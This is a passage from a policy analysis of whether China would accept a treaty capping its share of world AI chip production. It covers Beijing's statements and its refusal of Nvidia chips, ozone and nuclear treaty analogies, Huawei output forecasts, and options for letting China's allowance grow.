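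Economists sometimes estimate a policy's effect on a company by building a weighted average of similar companies that tracks the company before the policy, then measuring how far the two diverge afterwards. This method needs several comparable companies that the policy did not affect. Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make logic chips in this class, and the export controls changed the sales of all three.

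Two competent experts would be unlikely to agree on how much China would have produced without the export controls. Experts already differ by more than a factor of two on how many advanced wafers SMIC actually processes. Inspectors could settle that question in a few weeks, but they would have nothing to inspect for the counterfactual. The studies that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites disagree even on whether the controls have held China back in the long run. One of them, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that Chinese efforts to design around the controls threaten to make them "less effective as a longer-term barrier".

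Public arguments about the controls would also make it harder to agree on the share China would have had without them, because each delegation could quote the other side's commentators in support of the quota it wants. Americans who defend the controls, as McGuire does, say that they have kept Huawei far behind, which implies that China's share would otherwise have been large. Global Times says that the controls' effect on China's AI development may prove increasingly limited, which implies a small share even without them.

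The parties could still appoint arbitrators to choose a number. Under final-offer arbitration, each side submits one figure and the panel must pick one of the two, which discourages extreme claims. But the panel would need some idea of a reasonable share, and the evidence would allow almost anything from China's present 4 percent to about a quarter. A counterfactual is more useful as a reason to prefer one measurable baseline over another, such as audited capacity over recent output, than as a baseline itself.

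China could not use most of a larger share at first. Fifteen percent of the 2026 total would be 3.6 million H100-equivalents, about four times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make even with its stockpiled and smuggled memory. Unless the restrictions on memory and equipment changed too, China would have to leave the extra allowance unused or sell it to producers that could use it.

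## What Beijing has said and done about limits

No government has proposed fixed national shares of the world's AI chip production, so China has not had to decide whether it would accept one. The closest evidence is its response to other limits and offers, including American calls to slow AI development, Nvidia chips sold on Washington's terms, and treaties on ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear weapons. Most of these responses suggest that China would reject a share frozen at its present output of computing power, but they are much weaker evidence that it would reject a share that could grow.

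### Replies to American calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to slow the development of their most capable systems. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Associated Press, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

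Two days later a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the essay. Guo replied that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. Neither the Associated Press nor Mint, which drew on Bloomberg, quotes him on chips. Mint reported that the question covered both the calls for a slowdown and the claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger the world. Guo may have been rejecting the slowdown, the American lead that Amodei wanted to protect, or both.

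A Global Times editorial, as quoted by Mint, was blunter, accusing Amodei of trying "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". It also argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI, which is a reason to include China in the rules rather than to have none. Qi's (2026) news report for the same paper, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cited Chinese experts who thought that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who opposed any moratorium both aimed to contain China. Commentators who hold that view would probably see a frozen share as another attempt at containment.

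Some later accounts merge the Foreign Ministry's response with that of the Global Times. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) says the Foreign Ministry dismissed the slowdown as a way to preserve American technological supremacy, but Mint attributes that charge to the Global Times, whose editorials do not commit the government.

Senior Chinese advisers gave a fuller answer at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Two days earlier, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had published new essays on the pace of AI, and Amodei had proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could deploy new AI capabilities. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told the forum that development was "paramount" and that China should not restrict it "because of one concern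 or another". The South China Morning Post reported his remarks, which Faisal and The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relay. Gao accepted restrictions on one class of system, those that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told the same forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. He wanted mandatory incident reporting and safety rules like those in civil aviation. Aviation regulators certify aircraft and investigate crashes, but they do not limit how many aircraft Boeing or Airbus may build. Gong's comparison implies that a chip quota would be the wrong kind of rule, whatever share it gave China, and Gao's remarks imply much the same. Gao also has an institutional interest, since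 his laboratory built a large computing cluster from Huawei's Ascend chips.

Neither man speaks for the government, but officials also combine concern about control with support for rapid development. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 that the world risked "losing control" of new technology if governance lagged behind, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. China's cyberspace regulator has updated its safety framework to address the possibility that AI will progress beyond human control, Mint reports. Xi Jinping called AI a driver of shared prosperity and common security when he opened the World AI Conference in July, according to Hong Kong's Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau (2026).

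The official principle most relevant to a quota dates from October 2023, when China asserted in its Global AI Governance Initiative that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or strength. A share frozen at 4 percent of computing power would be hard to reconcile with that principle, because it would divide the right to build AI hardware according to past output.

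### The Five-Year Plan and Chinese scholars

China's fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, commits officials to expanding the industry that a quota would limit. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other core technologies. A Hong Kong official told a forum in Beijing in March 2026 that the plan identified AI as a "core engine", according to *USITI attends ZGC Forum Annual Conference activities in Beijing* (2026), from Hong Kong's Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau. Reported Chinese targets for chip capacity, though unofficial, also imply expansion.

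After American complaints in 2018, Chinese officials largely stopped promoting Made in China 2025, an industrial programme for replacing foreign components with Chinese ones, by name, but investment in chips continued. A change of wording would not be enough under a quota, because inspectors would count wafers.

Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry institute in Beijing, told Ma that the replacement of foreign chips was "an unstoppable trend" whether Washington tightened or eased its controls. If he is right, an American offer to relax the controls would not be enough to make Beijing accept a low share. Xiang was speaking to a state newspaper that has often made this argument. But Chinese customers supplied 90.8 percent of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a quota on SMIC would mainly affect Chinese companies, which would have few other sources of advanced chips.

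Chinese scholars writing about limits on computing power have tended to treat them as an American tool. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a draft American rule that would have sorted the world's buyers of AI chips by purchase size. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, could have used an exemption with strict identity checks. Larger buyers would have needed Washington's approval before applying for a licence. For purchases of more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in the American AI industry. Washington withdrew the draft in March 2026.

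The Fudan University scholars object that this disclosure would run almost entirely one way, from foreign companies to Washington, and that American inspectors could enter data centres in other countries. They also suggest that Washington might prefer limited sales to a ban because a complete cut-off could make foreign companies develop substitutes faster, while limits on the number and performance of chips could hold them in a "long-term follower position". A treaty that froze China's share of chip production would hold China in that position.

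Some of these objections would not apply to an agreement that China helped write. Inspectors would enter TSMC's fabs as well as SMIC's, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues China could veto any limit. The long-term prospects for cooperation between China and the United States on AI are promising, according to a second commentary from Fudan University (2026), written after Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

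A few Chinese scientists favour rules that apply above a certain level of computing power. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese researchers including the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang joined Western colleagues in asking governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would show a government what its companies were training, but would not limit how much hardware they owned. No prominent Chinese scholar seems to have called publicly for a cap on computing power or chips. This is weak evidence of their private views, since anyone who did so would be opposing the national plan and supporting something close to American policy.

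### Why China turned down Nvidia's chips

China's handling of Nvidia's chips is better evidence than its statements, because China gave something up by refusing them. When Washington approved sales of the H20 in August 2025, China's cyberspace regulator had already summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip. Nvidia denied building any. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, especially for government work.

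The H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20 by the measure in the American rules. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In July an American trade official said very few H200s had reached China and Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

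If all ten companies had bought their full allowance, China would have received 750,000 H200s. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so Beijing was turning away up to 750,000 H100-equivalents, or about 85 percent of what Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce in 2026. Beijing did not refuse all Nvidia products, since IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 include many Nvidia chips, presumably mostly other models.

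Three motives could explain this. One is self-reliance, since keeping out Nvidia's chips guarantees customers for Huawei and SMIC. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, attributes the "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 to an effort to build a domestic industry. But he was defending American policy at the time, and he left out the role of China's customs authorities.

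Security fears are another possible motive. Fudan University notes that members of Congress introduced bills in May 2025 that would require controlled chips to verify their location. A Chinese official could reasonably worry about what other data such a chip might send. That would explain keeping the H20 out of government offices. It is a weaker explanation for stopping shipments to ByteDance while Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, where American officials could reach the chips more easily.

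Beijing may also have been refusing chips to win better ones. Holding out against the H20 seemed to work, because Washington offered the much better H200 within months, in line with the "sliding scale" that Rhodium Group describes. But Beijing then blocked the H200 as well. The US trade representative said that chip controls did not come up when Trump and Xi met in May 2026, according to Stan. If Beijing had been bargaining for better chips, it would probably have raised the subject, although it may have been waiting for a better moment, and the account comes only from the American side.

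Self-reliance explains the record best, although Beijing gave up fairly little for it by blocking chips at customs while companies could still rent them abroad. The American rule of November 2026 has increased that sacrifice. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI allegedly delayed new models because it had lost access to advanced chips, and that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind the leading ones, compared with an estimate of three to six months in September. If Chinese customs keeps blocking the H200 through 2027 under these conditions, the self-reliance explanation will be much stronger. If it lets the chips in, the earlier refusal will look more like something Beijing could do at the time without giving up much.

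If Beijing turned away Nvidia's H200s for the sake of self-reliance, it gave up computing power now so that Chinese companies could make more of it later. Under a treaty that froze its share of chip production, China would have to give up that growth. It could keep its present production and perhaps buy the rest from abroad, but it would then be accepting the dependence on Nvidia that it had refused.

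### What the 2026 talks agreed

AI came up at all three substantial meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026. In Beijing in May they discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing. They also set up a Board of Trade, which the Council on Foreign Relations says is for bargaining over "non-sensitive goods" and excludes advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls. Neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technological competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

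The September summit in Washington went further. The White House announced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, which it calls "super intelligence", and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. The next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments had not said which incidents would count or what each would have to tell the other.

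It is unclear how much has happened since. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, links to Sputnik's 11 November report that the two countries had launched the dialogue. But according to The Free Press Journal, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on it at the Shenzhen summit a week later. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong urged the two sides to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which ones they must report.

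In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi asked the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The American rule on rented computing power came out three days before the meeting. After the meeting, Bessent said that American AI laboratories still needed to keep their technological lead.

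China has so far agreed with Washington on principles, talks and a way to report accidents. Neither the September nor the November agreement limits chips or would reduce China's production. A quota would require Beijing to give up chips it could otherwise make and to let foreigners check its compliance.

Washington has never specified how large a lead over China it wants. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people there how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Freezing China's share would at least give the lead a number, since Nvidia produces about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei. But if Beijing agrees with Qian, it has little reason to believe that Washington would be satisfied with that lead.

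### The ozone treaty and the nuclear talks

China has accepted numerical limits on an industry before, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The protocol required countries to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and solvents that were destroying the ozone layer. Industrial countries measured their cuts from 1986 levels. Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay its cuts by ten years. Its baseline was its average use from 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

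China did not sign the Montreal Protocol, even though the text already included a grace period and a later baseline. In London in 1990, the parties added a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined, a provision made chiefly with China and India in mind. China joined in June 1991.

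The terms allowed China 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year, or roughly 345,000 tonnes for a population of about 1.15 billion, several times what the country was using. Chinese factories could expand for years before the baseline period began. China ended most CFC production in 2007, ahead of its 2010 deadline, although atmospheric scientists later traced new illegal emissions to its eastern provinces. It also accepted the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers a later family of refrigerants. China's baseline under the amendment is 2020 to 2022, plus an additional allowance, while most industrial countries use 2011 to 2013.

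Beijing has refused any numerical limit on its nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, and Trump wants a new one that includes China. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). It wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts first, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

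Beijing has been much more willing to agree on nuclear principles. In January 2022 it joined the other four recognised nuclear powers in a statement, published by The White House (2022), that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders of China, Russia and the United States repeated this in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Xi also proposed a crisis communication channel. In May China and Russia had criticised Washington for letting New START lapse, Gulf Today (2026) reports, although China had never accepted the treaty's limits. The AI talks have followed the same pattern of shared principles, a dialogue and a crisis channel, without numerical limits.

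China's shares are also similar, at just under 6 percent of the warheads in the three arsenals (about 600 of some 10,600) and about 4 percent of the AI computing power that Huawei and Nvidia produce. A treaty that froze the three arsenals in proportion would be the nuclear equivalent of freezing China's share of AI chip production, and China will not discuss one.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a partial counterexample. China signed it in 1996 after 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and so accepted a permanent gap in test data. But it finished a last series of tests before signing, and the treaty set the same limit, zero, for every country. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

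A chip quota with frozen shares resembles the warhead talks more than the ozone treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, every country was phasing out the same chemicals and could switch to others, so a country that started late was behind only until the others had finished. Producing more of those chemicals also gave no military advantage. Frozen chip shares would keep the leader ahead for as long as the agreement lasted, in a technology that has no substitute and that both governments connect with military strength.

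The Protocol is still the better guide to what might change Beijing's mind, because China first stayed out of it and then joined. Industrial countries paid for China's transition because CFCs damaged the ozone layer wherever they came from. An American government that saw AI as a danger to everyone, regardless of who built it, would have a similar reason to offer China better terms. Trump does not see AI that way. Mint reports that in September he called concerns about AI safety a "hoax".

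### What a public refusal reveals about private terms

Governments often refuse in public what they would consider in private, so the Chinese statements are weaker evidence of Beijing's position than they might seem. Guo, Gao and the Global Times were also responding to proposals for slower AI development, some of which came with continued restrictions on China. None of them was responding to a quota that gave China a share, or to the choice of wafers, chips or computing power as its unit. China's share would start several times higher if it were frozen in wafers rather than in computing power, so Beijing might judge the two quite differently.

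Some simple arithmetic illustrates how little a refusal reveals. Suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent chance that Beijing would privately accept a share frozen at its present computing power. Even a government that would accept has reason to refuse at first, so say it would do so 80 percent of the time, and a government that would not accept 95 percent of the time. After hearing the refusal, the observer should lower the chance only from 20 to 17 percent:

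(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

Blocking Nvidia's H200 chips was a sacrifice, so a government content to stay behind would be less likely to do it. If such a government would block them 30 percent of the time, and one determined to grow would do so 70 percent of the time, the chance that Beijing is content to stay behind drops from 17 percent to about 8 percent. These probabilities are all invented, but under a wide range of others, what Beijing did with Nvidia's chips should still count for more than what its spokesmen said.

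Reports of private talks are not necessarily more reliable. In May Trump told reporters that he had raised a cap on warheads with Xi and received a "very positive response", according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). American officials had sent detailed nuclear proposals to Russia and China earlier in the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Six months after Trump's remarks, the three leaders met in Shenzhen and announced no talks on a cap. It seems likely that Trump mistook politeness for interest, although Xi may have been more open in private than his government was in public, and six months is not long in arms control.

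China refused to sign the ozone treaty in 1987 because it objected to the terms, but it joined once the parties added money to a baseline that already allowed for growth. Similarly, a Chinese refusal today is good evidence that Beijing would reject a share frozen at about 4 percent of computing power while the export controls stayed in place. The chance that it would accept such a share is probably below one in ten. But a refusal is poor evidence about whether it would accept a quota with a later baseline or a rising share.

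A Chinese counter-proposal would be much more informative than another refusal. On nuclear weapons, Beijing has at least named a condition, which is that the two larger powers cut first. It has not publicly named a condition for chips, and Washington has not asked for one.

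## Room to grow, and whether joining beats staying out

Beijing would probably refuse a share frozen at its present output of computing power, but refusing makes sense only if China could do better without an agreement. How well it would do outside one depends on how many AI chips Huawei could make over the next few years, mostly with Chinese memory and SMIC's wafers, and on how many Nvidia would make over the same period.

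### Huawei's output without an agreement

Epoch AI projects just under 1 million H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2028 and nearly 100 million from Nvidia. The Huawei figure counts only chips with Chinese-made HBM. Epoch assumes that CXMT will be starting 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, and that Huawei's share of that memory will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent as other Chinese designers compete for it.

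The 26 to 1 gap of 2026 is not directly comparable, because it includes chips with foreign memory, and Huawei's foreign stockpile is about to run out. With Chinese HBM alone, the 2026 gap would be about 200 to 1. Huawei's domestic supply chain is therefore catching up, even though its total output will fall further behind Nvidia's once the stockpile is gone. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia will also get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times.

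Huawei could reduce the drop with chips that use slower memory, as it apparently did with the Ascend 950PR. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei plans an Ascend 960PR for the third quarter of 2027, which suggests it may continue that line. Its roadmap gives the 960 twice the speed of the 950. If Huawei made 750,000 such chips with slower memory in 2028, they would add about 0.76 million H100-equivalents, making the gap that year a little under 60 to 1. Epoch AI sees no plan for this in Huawei's published memory specifications.

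Smuggling would not bring Huawei close to Nvidia. Even if Huawei spent more than $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could give it, it would produce only 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

McGuire, who starts from chip counts instead of memory, gives a higher estimate of Huawei's output. He assumes 2 million Ascend 950s in 2027 in one scenario and 4 million in the other, or about 1 million to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is 1 to 2 percent of his figure for Nvidia. In both forecasts, Huawei loses ground to Nvidia once its foreign memory runs out, though they differ on how much Huawei will make.

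Forecasts for 2030 are much less certain. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its production of memory wafers by then and to use more than 30 percent of them for HBM, up from 9 percent in 2026. Epoch AI also considers a more optimistic case, in which all Chinese memory makers together start 2 million wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. HBM wafer starts would then be 18 times their late-2026 level, and Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If HBM wafer starts grew tenfold instead, in line with the analysts' expectations for CXMT, Huawei could make about 7 million to 10 million by the same calculation.

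Epoch AI calls its 2030 estimate far rougher than the others. One reason is that it assumes Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose specifications are not public, and that the 980 is eight times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the extra speed would have to come from more silicon. Each chip would then need about 5,300 mm² of working logic, compared with 800 mm² in the 950. Making 3 million to 4.5 million of them would take roughly 77,000 to 115,000 wafers a month at a 30 percent yield, or 46,000 to 69,000 at 50 percent.

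SMIC and the Huawei-linked fabs might manage that, but only by giving AI chips most of their advanced capacity. Index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips*, a weak second-hand source, reports that Morgan Stanley expects China to have capacity for 50,000 wafers a month at 12 nm and below in 2030, with yields of around 50 percent. If that is right, making even the low end of the 12 million to 18 million would take nearly all of China's advanced wafers. The optimistic case therefore needs logic production to grow almost as strongly as memory production.

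### What a frozen share would cost

If an agreement began in 2027, capped total output at its 2026 level and froze every producer's share, Huawei's allowance would equal its 2026 output of 0.88 million H100-equivalents a year. That is 3.7 percent of the 23.9 million that Huawei and Nvidia together produce in 2026. Counting other producers would lower Huawei's share but not its allowance, because the total would rise too. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a summary of its research on AI hardware, puts shipments of Google's TPU chips at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

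At first the frozen share might not reduce China's output at all. If output of chips with Chinese HBM grew at a steady rate between 2026 and 2028, Huawei would make only about 0.3 million H100-equivalents of them in 2027, and it might stay below its allowance even with chips that use slower memory included. In 2028 the frozen share would reduce its output by about 0.1 million H100-equivalents counting only chips with Chinese HBM, or perhaps 0.9 million if it also sold many chips with slower memory.

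In the optimistic case, China would give up 11 million to 17 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If output grew steadily from 2028 to the middle of that range, China would give up about 17 million over the four years, four-fifths of them in 2030. Even under a more cautious forecast of 7 million, Huawei would make eight times its frozen allowance.

The United States would give up much more than China, and sooner. Nvidia would make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2028 instead of nearly 100 million, a loss of around 75 million, while Huawei would lose between 0.1 million and 0.9 million. A Chinese government that mainly feared the American lead would find this very attractive, because the cap would keep the gap at 26 to 1 instead of 60 to 1 or 100 to 1.

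It is less clear which choice would leave China closer to the United States in 2030. Epoch AI gives no Nvidia forecast for that year. If Nvidia stayed at its 2028 output and Huawei made 15 million H100-equivalents, the gap would be about 7 to 1, far better for China than the frozen share. But the projections for 2026 to 2028 have Nvidia's output roughly doubling each year. If it kept doubling, it would reach 400 million in 2030 and the gap would be about 27 to 1, almost exactly the gap under the frozen share. According to Epoch AI, world sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. If Nvidia's output grew at that rate, the gap would be about 40 to 1.

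If Beijing cares about its own total output, it should refuse the frozen share unless it expects Chinese chipmaking to stall. If it cares about its position relative to the United States, it should accept the share if it thinks Nvidia could more than double its output every year to 2030, and refuse it if it expects Nvidia to slow down.

Relative position also depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that China has received about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, including chips it made itself, while the United States has received 72 percent. China owns a larger share of the chips than it produces because it has bought and smuggled foreign ones. If its production share were frozen and it imported no chips, its share of the world's stock would gradually fall towards 4 percent as old chips wore out. Imports could also improve its position outside an agreement. McGuire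 calculates that 3 million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. That would be more than three times the frozen allowance, though Beijing has so far rejected most of these chips.

China would do best if other countries limited their chip production and it did not. Nvidia would then make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and Huawei 12 million to 18 million, more than half as many. Washington has no reason to allow this. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which is why their draft requires both countries from the start. If China refused to join, there would probably be no cap.

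Other countries could also make staying out less attractive. Under the draft, members would refuse by default to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, and could later ban them from renting chips in member countries. Scher and colleagues count making chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. But China already faces many of these restrictions. The threat would be stronger if other suppliers of equipment and parts, such as Japan and the Netherlands, took part fully. It could also confirm Beijing's belief that the scheme was meant to contain China.

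### Whether Beijing would believe the forecasts

Chinese planners have better information about SMIC, CXMT and Huawei than Epoch AI or McGuire does, and may expect more from those companies. They also have a reason to distrust McGuire, who uses his forecast to argue for keeping the export controls.

They could find outside support for a more hopeful view. Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Ascends, and they expect it to be more than capable of meeting a large domestic demand for logic dies, although they find that memory is the tighter limit. Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* reports that Chinese chipmakers' first-half profits jumped 2,850 percent, and that ASML's shares fell after a report that a Chinese state-backed company was starting to mass-produce lithography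 machines. The profits are poor evidence about AI chips because much of the money comes from ordinary memory and older processes. The lithography report would matter more only if the machines were good enough for advanced layers.

Events since the projections slightly favour Huawei. Epoch AI expects the first large systems built on the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, but Huawei has since brought the 960DT forward to the start of 2027. An earlier launch would raise Huawei's output if the new chip gets more computing power from each gigabyte of HBM, but it would not increase the supply of HBM.

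For China to do better outside the agreement in 2028 on the relative measure, Huawei would have to make more than about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times the projection based on Chinese HBM. This is unlikely but possible. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals the gap is still more than 20 to 1, so a Chinese official could accept this analysis and still see a small chance of beating 26 to 1.

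Few forecasts cover the years after 2030, when China may expect to catch up. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic in its Ascend chips from 2030, and Chinese EUV machines are likely to arrive only after that. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI developers can build superintelligent systems safely, which could take decades. Beijing would have to weigh a few years in which a frozen share helped it against an unknown number of later years in which the share might hold it back.

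A frozen share is also a problem for the other parties. If it limits China little until 2028 but a lot by 2030, Beijing could join in 2027, benefit while the cap held Nvidia back, and leave once its own fabs were ready. A share that could grow would give Beijing less reason to do that.

### Six forms of growth room

A deal could give China room to grow in several ways, and negotiators could combine them. In the formulas below, Q is China's allowance, T is the cap on total output, S is China's share, and a zero marks the starting value.

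A **minimum quantity** would let China make a fixed amount however low the cap went. If the parties halved the cap, a 3.7 percent share would fall to 0.44 million H100-equivalents, but a minimum of 0.88 million would stay the same, so China's share would rise. The minimum would let China increase output only if the parties set it above what China makes now.

The allowance rises by a fixed **yearly percentage** g, so an initial allowance of Q₀ becomes Q₀(1 + g)ᵗ after t years. The yearly increases are small at first and become large.

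Under a **stepped schedule**, the treaty lists an allowance for each year, such as 0.88 million until 2028, 2 million in 2029 and 3 million in 2030. This avoids later arguments over a formula, but the numbers may no longer make sense if the technology changes. The later baseline and grace period that China received under the Montreal Protocol worked somewhat like this.

**Convergence on a target share.** China's share moves from its starting value S₀ to an agreed target S* over n years, so that after t years S = S₀ + (S* − S₀) × t/n. The target could come from one of the baselines that gave China a larger starting share, such as its capacity or population.

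China could keep its original allowance and receive a larger share of any increase in the cap. Its allowance would then be Q = Q₀ + m(T − T₀), where Q₀ is the original allowance, T − T₀ is the increase in the cap and m is China's share of that increase. Suppose the cap rose by 10 percent, or 2.4 million, and China received a fifth of the increase. Its allowance would rise by 54 percent to 1.36 million, while everyone else could still make 8 percent more than before. This would suit the draft by Scher and colleagues, which leaves room for some expansion. If the cap never rose, though, China would gain nothing.

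Under **growth earned by inspection results**, each increase takes effect only after inspectors have confirmed the previous year's declarations. The parties could attach this condition to any of the other forms. It would need a test that inspectors could apply without a vote. If the Executive Council had to approve every increase, Washington could veto each one, and China would have no guaranteed growth.

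The table applies two of these forms to the example, with the cap held at 23.9 million. One raises China's allowance by 25 percent a year. The other moves its share to 15 percent by 2030, roughly the share Huawei might have had without the controls on memory. Both percentages are illustrative. The second column shows Huawei's output outside the agreement using only Chinese HBM, except in 2026, when it also includes chips made with foreign and slower memory. The 2027 and 2029 figures in that column are interpolated.

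| Year | Outside the agreement | Frozen share | 25% a year | Convergence on 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2027 | about 0.3 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 1.56 |
| 2028 | just under 1 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 2.23 |
| 2029 | about 4 | 0.88 | 1.72 | 2.91 |
| 2030 | 12–18 | 0.88 | 2.15 | 3.58 |
| China's share in 2030 | depends on Nvidia | 3.7% | 9% | 15% |
| Nvidia's output for each unit of Huawei's in 2030 | 7 to 40 | 26 | 10 | 6 |

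All quantities are in millions of H100-equivalents.

Neither form would give China close to what it could get in 2030 by staying out, on the optimistic estimate. Allowing even 12 million would require a yearly increase of 92 percent and give China half of the world's permitted output. No growth clause under a cap this tight can therefore satisfy a government that mainly wants more computing power. Such a government would need a higher cap or chips from abroad.

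Room to grow helps a government much more if it cares about its relative position. Under the agreement, China could reach a ratio of 10 to 1 or 6 to 1. Without the agreement, Huawei would need both the optimistic memory case and a sharp slowdown at Nvidia to do as well. Joining would also make that result much more certain, although China would still have to build enough capacity to use its allowance.

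Convergence in equal steps would give China most of its extra room before it could use it. In 2027 its allowance would be 1.56 million, while Chinese HBM might support only about 0.3 million and slower memory perhaps 0.4 million more. A yearly percentage increase better matches the likely growth of Chinese production. The timing would matter less if China could save unused allowances, but it could then produce a large number of chips in a single year, which the other parties would dislike.

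Under a fixed cap, every chip added to China's allowance comes out of someone else's. By 2030 Nvidia would have to make 5.5 percent fewer H100-equivalents than in 2026 under the 25 percent rule, and 12 percent fewer under convergence. Giving China a larger share of future increases in the cap would avoid these cuts, which probably makes it the easiest option for Washington to accept.

A quota counted in wafers would leave China some room to grow even if the parties froze it. Huawei's 86,000 wafers a year, all used for Ascend 950 dies at a 30 percent yield, would give about 0.93 million H100-equivalents. If SMIC doubled its yield and increased its transistor density by a fifth, the same wafers would give about 2.2 million, roughly what the 25 percent rule would allow in 2030. Nvidia would also get more computing power from each wafer. Its Rubin chips have about the same area of compute silicon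 as the Blackwell chips they replace but are 2.6 times as fast, at least in the 4-bit arithmetic often used to run finished models. So China's output would grow, but its gap with Nvidia would probably stay much the same.

### The risk that a member builds fabs and leaves

The most serious objection to giving China room to grow is that fabs outlast agreements, which is also why Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Room to grow would give China a legal reason to expand, and China would keep the extra capacity if it left the agreement.

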